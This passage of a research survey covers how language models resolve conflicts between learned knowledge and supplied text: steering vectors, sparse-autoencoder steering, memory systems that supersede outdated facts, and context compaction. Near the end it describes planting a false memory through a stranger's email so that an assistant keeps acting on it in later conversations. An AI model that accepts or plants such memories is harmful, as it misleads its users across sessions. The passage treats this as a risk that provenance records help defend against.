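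$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(\text{instruction}, \text{passage}_i, \text{question}_i) - h(\text{question}_i)\right]$$

As the model writes its answer, the software adds $2v$ to the hidden state of each new token at that layer. This requires no retraining or extra runs of the model.

The table shows how often, in percent, Llama-3.1-8B gave the answer stated in a passage that the benchmark's makers had altered. The prompt in the second column presents the passage as something Bob said and asks for Bob's opinion.

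| Questions | No remedy | Prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 35.3 | 70.4 | 70.9 | 77.5 |
| Several steps, one altered fact | 30.2 | 36.9 | 54.5 | 48.9 |
| Several steps, several altered facts | 12.5 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 48.6 |

On simple questions, the prompt alone did as well as steering. On questions with several steps, steering did clearly better, and combining it with the prompt made the results worse. Training the model on 13,500 examples and also using the prompt gave the highest scores on all three sets, between 59% and 81%. In Llama-3.1-70B, steering raised the score on simple questions from 47.3% to 65.9%, about the same as the prompt's 64.0%.

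Steering that is too strong damages the text. On another sample of simple questions, with the vector doubled, the model gave the passage's answer 70.8% of the time, and only 0.2% of its replies were noticeably repetitive. With the vector multiplied by four, it gave the passage's answer 24.3% of the time, and 52.9% of its replies were repetitive.

As with context-aware decoding, the scores count repeating a false passage as a success. One passage gave the United Kingdom's currency as the Swedish krona. Without steering, Llama correctly answered that the currency is the pound sterling, "not the Swedish krona", which usefully warns the reader about the passage. With steering, it answered with the krona.

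### Steering with sparse autoencoders

A vector like this one may change many things at once, because each number in a hidden state contributes to several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each entry, called a feature, ideally stands for one concept. Each feature also has its own vector, which researchers can add to the hidden state or subtract from it.

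Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used this to steer models in both directions. Their method, SPARE, compares cases where a model followed an altered passage with cases where it kept its learned answer, and selects the features that best predict which happened. To steer towards the passage, it changes the hidden state $h$ to

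$$h' = h + \alpha\,[\,g(z^{+}) - g(z^{-})\,], \qquad z^{-}_i = \min(z_i, m_i), \quad z^{+}_i = \max(c_i - z_i, 0)$$

Here $z_i$ is the current strength of feature $i$, and $g$ turns features back into a vector. If feature $i$ is linked to the learned answer, $m_i$ is its typical strength; otherwise $m_i$ is zero. The value $c_i$ is defined the same way for features linked to the passage. If a feature linked to the learned answer has a strength of 2 and $m_i$ is 3, the method removes 2. If a feature linked to the passage has a strength of 1 and $c_i$ is 4, it adds 3.

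With name-swapped passages, SPARE raised the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that matched the passage from 42.7% to 77.7%. Steering towards the model's learned answers raised their share from 26.6% to 47.5%. A few examples of the desired behavior in the prompt worked almost as well, reaching 73.4% and 43.7%, respectively. Models were harder to steer towards their own knowledge than towards the passage. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) likewise found copying easier to induce than recall.

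SPARE may use more than 50 features in a single layer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found that steering with some of these features works better than steering with all of them. Their method, KPI, strengthens one feature at a time, records which others this strengthens, and keeps those that many others strengthen. In Gemma-2-9B, this left eight features. The first two columns of the table show how often steering made a model follow a name-swapped passage it had ignored. The last two show how often the model still answered correctly when there was no conflict, where unsteered models scored 99–100%.

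| Model | Conflict: SPARE | Conflict: KPI | No conflict: SPARE | No conflict: KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.8 | 72.8 | 88.2 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 | 50.7 | 84.5 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.5 | 79.3 | 76.8 | 99.2 |

The reduction in side effects is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 18% over SPARE, but more than half of it comes from one of six comparisons, in which SPARE used badly chosen layers.

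### A comparison by another group

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (October 2026), Lou, Hu and colleagues compared eight such methods with their own and found much smaller effects than originally reported. ContextFocus raised Llama-3.1-8B's use of name-swapped passages by 7.4 points, compared with 19.9 in Anand and colleagues' test on the same dataset. SPARE raised Gemma-2-9B's use of them by 15.7 points, compared with 27.8 originally. The prompts and scoring differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

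Their own method uses the difference between the model's hidden states for a question with a conflicting passage and for the same question alone. It scored highest in many of the comparisons, but in fewer than the results table shows. For Llama with name-swapped passages, the table marks the method's 55.5% as the best result, but ContextFocus scored 56.8%.

Lou and colleagues then applied their vector to other tasks without refitting it. Llama's score rose from 62% to 82% on RGB, where the retrieved documents contain deliberately false facts, much like the data that produced the vector. On other tasks, the gains were mostly small. Llama went from 23.7% to 25.8% on questions with ordinary search results, from 43.2% to 45.4% on long chat histories, and from 33.6% to 35.0% on following formatting rules. When there was no conflict, steering Llama towards the context turned 8–15% of its correct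 answers into wrong ones, depending on the dataset. A system that steers every answer could therefore introduce more errors than it fixes if conflicts are rare.

### Readable errors that steering doesn't fix

Making a model follow a passage is easier than making it act on a judgement that only a probe has revealed. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026, *Interpretability without actionability*) tried to make models act on such judgements, using 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen2.5-7B detected 65 of the hazards (45%), while a probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers then tried to correct the 79 misses without losing the 65 detections.

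| Change to the hidden states | Misses corrected | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best version corrected only a quarter of the misses. The main results also leave out false alarms on harmless cases, which would rise if the vector simply made Qwen call more cases urgent.

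Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions, but they calculate it by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, and these are different kinds of measure. The program that scored the replies also missed many valid warnings, and a better program put Qwen's detection rate at 73%. Differences in where the cases came from also helped the probe. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients' records. A probe that recognised only which source a case came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

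The test of sparse autoencoders was weak too. The autoencoder was trained on only these 400 cases, and using it changed no outputs. Even random features had no effect, which may point to a fault in the set-up.

Other studies also find that a signal a probe can read is not always useful for steering. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which also concerns medical questions, the probe's confidence in a case had almost no correlation with the effect of steering on it (−0.002). *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studied whether models acknowledge a hint in their reasoning. On the one dataset tested for this, steering worked no better where a probe could detect the acknowledgment more accurately.

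One explanation is that a probe can use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that later layers don't use. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested this by restricting probes to directions where a change strongly affects later layers. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and steering worked much better with the restricted probes. Ordinary probes had therefore relied partly on information that has little influence on the output.

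### Steering that already contains the answer

When steering corrects a model's error, the researchers may have supplied the right answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe that identified the truth perfectly, but small amounts of steering along the probe's direction had no consistent effect. One variant of the experiment used the correct label to decide whether to add or subtract the steering vector. The paper acknowledges that no deployed system could do this, because a system that had the correct label would not need steering.

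The answer can also enter the vector less visibly. Suppose a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and nearly all its mistakes are on pairs where the right answer is "yes". The difference between its successes and its failures is then largely the difference between the two answers, so a vector built from that difference may just push the model towards one answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls this a label override. It proposes checking whether the vector still helps under a different rule, and balancing the right answers among the successes and failures before computing the vector.

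*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a stricter test. The study trained models with 7 billion weights to write down the state of a simple system after each operation, then changed the hidden representation of one state but left the written text alone. The models applied the next operation to the changed state, so they were computing with it. By the same reasoning, if steering changes an assistant's representation of the meeting place from Room A to Room B, the assistant should also give the floor and directions for Room B. If only the room number changes, steering has probably just made one word more likely. The study warns that other edits that change behavior may not work the way its own did.

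### Acting on a probe without steering

A system can use the information a probe finds even if the model does not. Huq and colleagues' classifier could let the model answer when the evidence is sufficient, start another search when it is insufficient, and warn the user when documents conflict. The system makes fewer mistakes if it acts only when the classifier is confident. Across 12 models, accuracy averaged 94.3% on the half of the items where the classifier was most confident, with false answers at 1.3%. After steering failed to correct the answers, *Decodable but Not Corrected* used its signal to decide when to abstain.

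For the office assistant, such a classifier might flag that Monday's and Tuesday's messages give different rooms, but it has no label for which room is current. It also needs access to hidden states, so for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, only the developers could add one.

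## Can a memory system remove outdated facts before the model reads them?

A memory system runs before the model does, so it can help closed models too. If it sets Monday's invitation aside when Tuesday's correction arrives, the model reads only the correction to Room B. Removing the outdated statement worked well in the earlier tests of small Qwen models, but the researchers knew which statement to remove, while a real system has to work that out from the messages.

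### Four ways to store a change

A system that holds Monday's invitation and then receives Tuesday's correction has four main options:

- Keep both, and let the search return whichever resembles the question more.
- Keep both, but rank the search results by date.
- Overwrite Room A with Room B.
- Keep Room A but mark it as superseded, so that ordinary searches skip it.

To overwrite or mark the old room, the system has to recognise that both messages concern the location of the same meeting. Ranking by date depends on this too, because a newer message about a different meeting shouldn't outrank the older one about this meeting. The system can make this comparison when it writes a memory, when it reads one to answer a question, or both.

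*What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) describes a simple way to mark outdated facts. Each fact belongs to a slot, such as "location of the project meeting", and the system marks a fact as superseded only if an active fact in the same slot can replace it. The old record then points to its replacement, and the original observation stays in the log. Slot names must match exactly, apart from capitals and spaces, so a fact stored under "meeting room" could not replace one stored under "meeting location".

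*MEMOIR* (2026) is more cautious. It treats a statement as outdated only if a newer one is close in meaning, a word-based detector flags a contradiction between them, and at least two of three differently worded checks indicate that the newer statement replaces the older one. *MEMOIR* has not yet tested this step at realistic scale.

### Correct search results, wrong answers

*StaleBench* (Murshed, November 2026) compared these options on 892 real facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team or a politician's office. Murshed turned each version of a fact into a short sentence, stored the year separately, and gave the memory the sentences in order. He tuned the methods on 424 of the facts and tested them on the other 468.

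The questions were about current facts and contained no clues to the answers, as in "Which team does Peter Sagan play for now?" Every stored sentence about Sagan's team names Sagan, so similarity to the question doesn't distinguish the latest sentence from outdated ones. The top search result was outdated for 53% of the questions.

Murshed then gave the top five results to two models, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6. The table gives percentages. Ranking by date puts the newer of the two most similar sentences first.

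| Method | Top result current | Old and current versions both in top five | Qwen right | GLM right | Qwen right, years shown | GLM right, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 46.4 | 97.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Rank by date | 92.5 | 97.4 | 32.9 | 67.7 | 95.7 | 94.4 |
| Overwrite if wording is similar | 85.9 | 13.7 | 87.4 | 87.2 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Overwrite if the name matches | 97.2 | 0.0 | 97.9 | 97.4 | 97.9 | 97.0 |
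| Match names when reading only | 98.9 | 99.8 | 32.7 | 68.4 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
| Match names when reading and writing | 98.9 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

Ranking by date doubled the share of questions with a current top result, yet Qwen's answers got worse. The cleanest comparison is between matching names only when reading and matching them at both stages, because the two methods returned the same top result for all 468 questions and differed only in whether old versions followed it. Without years, leaving out the old versions raised Qwen's score by 65.6 points and GLM's by 29.5.

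However, without years, the models could not tell from the prompt which sentence was current. The gap therefore measures how much an unlabelled contradiction lowers accuracy, not how often models ignore a clear correction. Qwen mostly followed whichever sentence came last. It was right 99.1% of the time with only the current sentence, 85.0% with one old sentence before it and 31.4% with one old sentence after it. Software usually lists the best search result first, so ranking by date puts the old versions closest to the question. Reversing the date-ranked list raised Qwen's accuracy from 32.9% to 70.3%.

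In this test, where the dates were reliable, showing the years worked almost as well as removing old versions. Removal still halved the size of the store, and it helps when a memory has no reliable dates. It also works better for facts that change often. Ranking by date put the current version first 96.7% of the time for facts with two versions, but only 53.3% of the time for the 45 facts with three or more, because the newest version was often not among the two sentences it compared.

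### Recognising the same fact

The high scores for name matching depend on how Murshed wrote the sentences. In the main test, each sentence repeats the subject's full name. People usually give someone's full name once and then shorten it, so Murshed repeated the test with "Marcelo Ebrard" in the first sentence and "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard" in later ones. The table shows the percentage of top results that were current.

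| How the system matches facts | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording, when writing | 85.9 | 51.3 |
| Exact name, when writing | 97.2 | 16.9 |
| Language model (GLM-4.6), when writing | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| Approximate name, when writing | 96.8 | 71.4 |
| Approximate name, when writing and reading | 98.9 | 83.1 |
| List of all short names, when writing and reading | 99.4 | 91.2 |
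| Perfect matching, when writing | 97.9 | 82.7 |

Exact matching fails because the later sentences don't contain the full name "Marcelo Ebrard", so the system stores them as separate facts. Even perfect name matching when storing facts reaches only 82.7%, because the search still has to connect a question about "Marcelo Ebrard" with a sentence about "Ebrard". Applying the same name matching to the question avoids that problem and requires no extra model calls.

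The language model's usual mistake was failing to merge versions that belonged together. With short names, the four candidates it saw included the right entry 86% of the time, but it often still kept the versions separate. The comparison slightly favors the name-matching methods, because they had a list of all the subjects and the language model did not.

Approximate matching can't connect a real nickname such as "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi, but a list of nicknames can. The test makes matching easier than it would be in an office. Its questions always use the full name, and its 468 facts concern 467 different subjects, so a name nearly always identifies one fact. An office mailbox contains many facts about the same meeting, such as its time, room and attendees, and a system that matched only the meeting's name would overwrite the time with the room.

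The same attribute can also be worded in different ways. The memory system in *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) has to recognise that "5K PB" and "personal best over 5 km" are the same attribute. It looks for similar attribute names and then asks a language model whether they mean the same thing. The model accepted 37 of 133 proposed matches when it saw only the names, but 2 of 135 when it also saw the values, possibly because two versions of a changing fact have different values by definition.

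### Existing memory software

Murshed also tested four existing designs on 150 of the facts, and each failed in a different way. Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the memory service Zep, marked the old fact as invalid for 157 of the 179 changes. But its default search doesn't use these marks, so its top result was current only 34.7% of the time. Ranking valid facts first raised that share to 83.3% and raised Qwen's accuracy from 59.3% to 89.3%.

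In version 0.1.118 of Mem0, a widely used memory layer, a model decided whether to add, update or delete a memory. In version 2.0.11, the ordinary way of storing information only adds memories, and it turned 329 sentences into 857 memories. A developer who upgraded would lose the update step even though the documented interface did not change.

The older version's own records also overstated how well it worked. The top memory was current 91.3% of the time according to those records, but 57.3% of the time according to the text of the memories. Some updates had changed a memory's label but left the old value in its text.

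LangMem, from the software company LangChain, rewrites memories. When GLM-4.6 managed the memory store, it combined sentences into career histories and added facts from after 2020 that it had never received. Qwen answered 61.3% of the questions correctly from these histories, compared with 83.3% when the smaller Qwen model had managed the store.

The best result came from ERASE, a published method that reviews the five most similar stored facts whenever a new one arrives. When GLM-4.6 reviewed the facts, Qwen answered 98.0% of the questions correctly. When Qwen reviewed them, the system deleted facts about people the new sentence didn't mention, and for 13.3% of the questions no version of the fact appeared in the results.

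### Letting a program apply the rule

After a search finds both the old and new versions of a fact, a memory system can choose between them in a separate step. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, June 2026) tested this on FactConsolidation, a benchmark of numbered statements in which a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one.

In the direct version, GPT-4o-mini reads ten retrieved statements and answers the question. In the other versions, it first lists every statement that matches the question. In a second step, either the model or ordinary code picks the matching statement with the highest number. The table gives percent accuracy for histories of different lengths, measured in tokens.

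| Method | 6,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 262,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63 | 70 | 75 | 61 | 67.2 |
| Extract, then the model applies the rule | 70 | 75 | 77 | 82 | 76.0 |
| Extract, then code applies the rule | 71 | 78 | 81 | 82 | 78.0 |

The full pipeline gained 10.8 points. Most of the gain came from the new first step, although the prompt, output format and sampling temperature changed along with it. Replacing the model with code in the last step contributed only 2.0 points, and nothing at the longest setting. The model could compare numbers well enough once it had a clean list. Code also gives the same result every time, and a developer can inspect how it reached that result.

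The gain didn't carry over to chat histories. On 45 LongMemEval questions about updated facts, the pipeline got 26 right and the direct method 29, a difference that could easily be chance. The direct method got five questions right that the pipeline got wrong, and none of the five simply asked for the newest value. Three called for a yes or no, which the pipeline didn't give, one asked for the previous value, and one required combining information over a period.

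### Updating facts as they arrive

Qin and Lu's system applies changes when they arrive and keeps the old values. In a simulated household, Qin and Lu moved an object up to eight times, mixed in the moves of four other objects, and asked where the first object was. A small model that read ten retrieved messages was right every time after one move, but 25.0% of the time after eight. Numbering the messages in order raised the score after eight moves to 64.3%. The system that updated the location after each message was always right, because it never had to reconstruct the order.

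The same approach did worse than searching the original messages on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, which come from less tidy, ordinary conversation. It scored 52.6%, compared with 69.2% for search, and gave outdated answers more often. People mention many changes in passing ("beat my PB of 25:50"), and the small model that extracted the facts missed them. A larger extractor recovered part of the loss, but old values still stayed active when the same attribute had different names.

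### Conflicts that should stay open

A later statement doesn't always replace an earlier one. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on simulated chat histories for 12 users, each about 200,000 tokens long. Some facts changed over time. Others were stable, as a place of birth would be, but a later message falsely contradicted them. In a third group, a user had several preferences, each true under different conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

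| System | Real change | Later false statement | Depends on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36.0 | 26.4 | 71.2 |
| LangMem | 49.7 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Letta | 39.6 | 22.2 | 84.4 |
| MemOS | 37.9 | 43.8 | 84.5 |
| Mem0 | 12.2 | 19.4 | 76.7 |
| Memobase | 40.6 | 41.7 | 24.3 |

LangMem was best at following real changes, but it tied for last when the later statement was false and was worst when the answer depended on conditions. No system exceeded 50% on real changes or on false later statements. When asked whether a stable fact had been contradicted, the best system detected the contradiction only 25% of the time.

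Qin and Lu's design, Memory of Memory, can store conflicting values without choosing between them. For each new observation, a model chooses an operation. "Accept" makes the new value current and keeps the old one, marked as superseded. "Contest" records both as alternatives, and "resolve" chooses between them when better evidence arrives. If two colleagues name different rooms and neither message is clearly more reliable, the assistant can report the disagreement until the organiser confirms a room.

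In 140 tests, two reports gave different locations for an object, and a later check established where it was. The memory system recorded the conflict every time and gave the right location after the check in 97.9% of cases. A model that instead read all the messages when answering detected the conflict almost as often (96.4%), but gave the right location after the check only 57.1% of the time.

The system can also undo a mistaken update. Suppose it changes a stored budget from $30,000 to $50,000, and the user later says, without repeating the old figure, that $50,000 was an error. The system can restore $30,000 because it recorded that $50,000 replaced it. It restored the earlier value in every case where it had made the wrong update, but never when the researchers made it delete old values, since there was nothing left to restore. Searching the original messages recovered the old value in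 92–98% of cases, so most of the benefit comes from not deleting it.

A language model chooses these operations, and it can choose wrongly. The Conflict Resolution Tracer, from Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, uses a fixed formula instead. It scores each claim $u$ by

$$\Psi(u) = \tfrac{1}{3}R(u) + \tfrac{1}{3}C(u) + \tfrac{1}{3}T(u)$$

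$R$ is recency, which by default halves every 24 hours. $C$ is the strength of the evidence, for example up to 0.90 for a database record and 0.10 for an unsigned claim. $T$ is the source's track record in that subject, starting at 0.5. If two scores differ by less than 0.05, the system keeps the existing claim active and stores the new one as a pending alternative. The system ignores agents' self-reported confidence.

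Suppose a calendar entry from one day ago lists Room B, and an unsigned email from a stranger now lists Room C. The calendar has a track record of 0.8, so its entry scores $(0.5 + 0.9 + 0.8)/3 = 0.73$. The email scores $(1 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.53$, so the system keeps Room B. If the calendar entry is five days old, its score falls to 0.58, and the email counts as a serious alternative. A room booking doesn't become less reliable after five days, so the half-life has to suit the kind of fact.

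Jlassi and colleagues compared this formula with always accepting the last claim. On a set of web questions, the formula reduced the share of decisions that chose a wrong claim over an available right one from 12.2% to 3.9%, but it decided only 20.6% of the cases instead of 89.5%. On a synthetic test, it reduced the share of wrong choices from 23.3% to 12.7%, but decided 57.7% of the cases instead of 96.6%. If every undecided case counts as an error, accepting the last claim does better on both tests. The formula is therefore useful mainly where a wrong memory does much more harm than an open question.

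### When the store is right and the answer is wrong

A model can fail even when its memory contains the update. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, October 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on FactConsolidation questions for which the search always returned the newest statement. The model's accuracy still fell from 45% to 32% as the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens.

They then gave the models four statements for each of 74 questions. With the newest statement and three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered every question correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the old version lowered accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and all 50 wrong answers gave the old value. The statements were numbered and the prompt explained that higher numbers were newer, so these models had the information needed to identify the newer statement,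 unlike the models in StaleBench's tests without years.

However, training may have made the models more likely to give the old values, because the benchmark's updates are invented. In one case, the old statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the update names Thomas Kyd.

Removing the old statement would prevent these errors, but not all errors about changed facts. CUPMem, for example, often detected a change but failed to account for it when planning. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, from August 2026, reports that the update was visible to the answering model in 67.8% of the failed planning answers.

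Because a draft answer often doesn't state the outdated facts it relies on, the study adds a check that starts from the memory instead. The check lists what has changed about the user, such as a move from Seattle to Austin, and tests whether the draft is consistent with each current fact. A change can trigger a repair only after code confirms that the quoted messages exist and that the supposed update is newer. On the STALE benchmark, the check raised the score from 68.6% to 73.6%, while a control with the same evidence and number of model calls reached 69.2%. Most of the gain was in planning.

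The check also rewrote 80% of answers in cases without a conflict, usually to add a question the user didn't need. Restricting it to clear repairs cut this to 3% and kept most of the gain, with a score of 72.3%. It didn't improve results on a harder set of 120 scenarios. Its code verifies dates and quotations but not meaning, and it accepted all 290 test pairs in which the newer message did not replace the older one.

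### What removal can destroy

If a system wrongly decides that two statements concern the same fact, overwriting deletes correct information. In StaleBench's test with short names, even the method that had a full list of those names mixed different facts in 25 slots. Marking old statements as outdated instead of deleting them gave the same accuracy when the matching was good and allowed mistakes to be repaired, but it roughly doubled the size of the store.

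Some questions also need the old entries. Answering "How many films have I watched?" depends on a series of messages that look like repeated updates to one fact. When Qin and Lu's system removed messages that seemed outdated from the search results for every question in LongMemEval, accuracy on such counting questions fell from 29.3% to 15.2%. The system avoided this loss when it first used the question to determine whether to remove anything.

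Ranking by date also needs correct dates, and overwriting needs messages to arrive in the right order. When Murshed shuffled the dates, the share of top results that were current fell from 92.5% to 48.4% for ranking by date but stayed at 97.2% for overwriting by name. Shuffling the order of arrival instead reduced the share for overwriting to 47.2% and left ranking by date unchanged. Overwriting only when the new statement has a later date protects against late arrivals but fails when the dates are wrong. After a wrong overwrite, the model receives only the outdated statement, with no sign of a conflict.

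An attacker can exploit the same rules by planting a false memory. If the system always trusts the newest message, a stranger's email about Room C can replace Room B with Room C in every later conversation, even after the email has left the prompt. Repeating the claim may strengthen it further. The Conflict Resolution Tracer freezes an entry when its value keeps switching back and forth, but Jlassi and colleagues' benchmarks don't test whether this stops a deliberate attack.

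Provenance, a record of where each memory came from, makes planted memories easier to find and undo. This record is more trustworthy when the software that receives a message writes it than when an agent does, because an agent can repeat a false claim of authority. But provenance doesn't show whether a memory is current. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that a note can link correctly to its source record even after a newer record has replaced it. In the paper's test archive, looking up the source also returns any newer record, so an agent can find the correction in one lookup, but only if it checks the source.

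## Is a shorter context better than a complete one?

Developers can remove more than outdated facts from a model's context. They can cut most of the text, including what is still true, but they disagree about whether this is wise. Some want to give the model the complete record and train it to handle the length. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* points out that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year and that models are getting much better at using them, which might eventually let a model learn from its whole work history.

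The opposing view is that the model should see only what it needs for the next step. *MoE-Context* (2026) runs a quick check before each step to select which messages, files and tool results to show in full. It replaces the rest with one-line notes, such as "read login.py, 300 lines", and the model can retrieve the originals.

In Chroma's test with chat histories, models did better when given only the relevant parts, but the researchers already knew which parts those were. A working system has to choose what to keep before it is clear what will be needed.

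### Replacing the history with a brief

Compaction replaces an agent's history with a short text that the model writes itself. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version tested at Nvidia, in which the agent works normally until its context reaches a threshold, such as 12,000 tokens. The software then tells the model to write down the state of its work, and starts a new conversation that contains only the original task and this text. This repeats each time the context reaches the threshold. If the task comes with long documents, the software stores them as files, and the model searches them for keywords and opens short passages around the matches.

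The researchers compared this with the full context on 13 benchmarks. The table gives percentage scores for seven of them, with the short version limited to 16,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Task | Claude Opus 4.5, full | Claude Opus 4.5, short | GPT-5.6 Sol, full | GPT-5.6 Sol, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | 70.0 | 68.8 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete command-line tasks | 47.2 | 48.3 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
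| FRAMES | Combine facts from Wikipedia articles | 81.0 | 79.6 | 90.2 | 87.1 |
| LongBench v2 | Answer questions about long texts | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG | Compare reports, legal cases or papers | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | Reason across several documents | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| RULER | Find and track planted facts | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |

Belcak and colleagues conclude that long contexts are unnecessary for such tasks. On the first three, where an agent builds up its own history, compaction lowered scores by at most 3.1 points. But most of these histories were not very long. Without a limit, the median conversation on SWE-bench Verified was 32,000 tokens for Opus and 18,000 for GPT. The results are weaker evidence about work that would fill a window of several hundred thousand tokens.

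The larger gains on long documents partly reflect an uneven comparison. Opus 4.5 accepts at most 200,000 tokens, but the RULER documents were 256,000 or 500,000 tokens long, so it can't have received them whole. GPT-5.6 Sol has a window of about a million tokens, but its full-context runs on RULER used almost the same number of input tokens as Opus's, so it probably received shortened documents too.

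The short version also gave the models more chances to reason. On LOONG's 1,600 questions, Opus wrote 0.3 million tokens with the full documents and 6.7 million when searching them. On LongBench v2, it wrote about 2 million either way, and its accuracy hardly changed. Searching was therefore about as good as reading everything, but the study doesn't show that a short context is better in itself.

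The 16,000-token limit hurt weaker models more. All five open-weight models lost accuracy on SWE-bench Verified. Four lost between 3.6 points (Qwen 3.6 27B) and 13.4 points (Step 3.7 Flash). The fifth, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between compactions.

On simpler questions about a history, small models may gain the most from compacting it. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a vendor's paper, reports that a model with 1.2 billion weights answered 42 of 239 such questions correctly with the full history and 80 with a compacted one. The much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash showed no significant difference.

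### Fewer tokens, but not always a lower bill

Belcak and colleagues measured the cost of running three open-weight models on rented hardware. Each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. They then estimated that if the providers of Opus and GPT passed on savings of this size, compaction would make long agent tasks on those models 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper.

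Providers don't currently price tokens this way. At list prices, the 16,000-token limit cut Opus's bill for SWE-bench Verified from $420 to $313 but raised GPT's from $168 to $203. Providers charge much less for text they have already processed, because they can reuse the stored computation. Compaction replaces some of that text and makes the model write more. On long documents, compaction saved money even at list prices. Opus's bill for LOONG fell from $1,368 to $502, and GPT's fell from $1,090 to $423.

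Better software could reduce the computation needed to edit a context. Normally, when text in the middle changes, the system must reprocess everything after it. In a second Nvidia study, *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) reused the stored computation for the unchanged text after an edit. This cut the work of processing the prompt by 4–15% per request in Qwen3.6-27B, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

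### What a summary leaves out

A summary can keep only what seems important when the model writes it. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that records coin tosses and later has to report one particular toss. It will eventually fail, because no short summary can hold every result. The software can keep the complete log outside the context and let the agent search it, but then the agent has to realise that something is missing from its summary.

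*Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) notes that in real tasks, summaries may also drop numbers that nobody expected to need. It reports that selecting relevant parts of the original conversation worked as well as using the full history, with only 5% of the text. However, a search for relevant parts can miss an earlier statement that shares few words with the request.

Standing rules are also easy to lose. If an employee once told the office assistant never to share attendee lists, a summary of this week's meetings may omit the rule because it wasn't about those meetings. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that compaction can lose user preferences when people give an agent feedback as it works. In their trials, ordinary summaries did worse because they gave every fact similar weight and overemphasised repeated ones. The best compactions were briefs for the remaining work,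 with a nearly exact copy of the task, the current plan, the conditions for finishing and pointers to useful files. *MoE-Context* goes further by pinning instructions so they always stay in the context.

Even a good summary may have no effect. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) gave agents records of earlier attempts and short lessons drawn from them, then altered or removed each kind of text. Changing the raw records clearly lowered performance, while changing the lessons often made almost no difference. Agents given the lessons alone still reacted only mildly to changes in the lessons' meaning.

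This is evidence against replacing experience with general advice, but it doesn't mean that agents ignore every kind of compaction. In one of Belcak and colleagues' experiments, the software discarded the conversation after every action, so the model had only the task and its own brief to work from. Opus still scored 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT scored 82.4%, which they could hardly have done without using the brief.

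### Searches that end too early

A long history can also lead an agent to put less effort into a task. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed four open-weight models through searches of up to 100 turns. As the searches grew longer, the models increasingly gave up or returned a wrong answer that they had doubted in their reasoning, long before the context window was full. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs and 53.4% of Qwen3.5-397B's ended in one of these two ways. These endings were also common when a model failed a question it usually got right.

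Long searches may end inconclusively more often because hard questions take longer, not because of length itself. But longer runs and runs with a higher share of failed attempts each tended to end inconclusively more often, even when the other factor was similar. Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching lowered the rate of inconclusive endings only from 58.2% to 57.8%, so the accumulated record of failure seems to matter.

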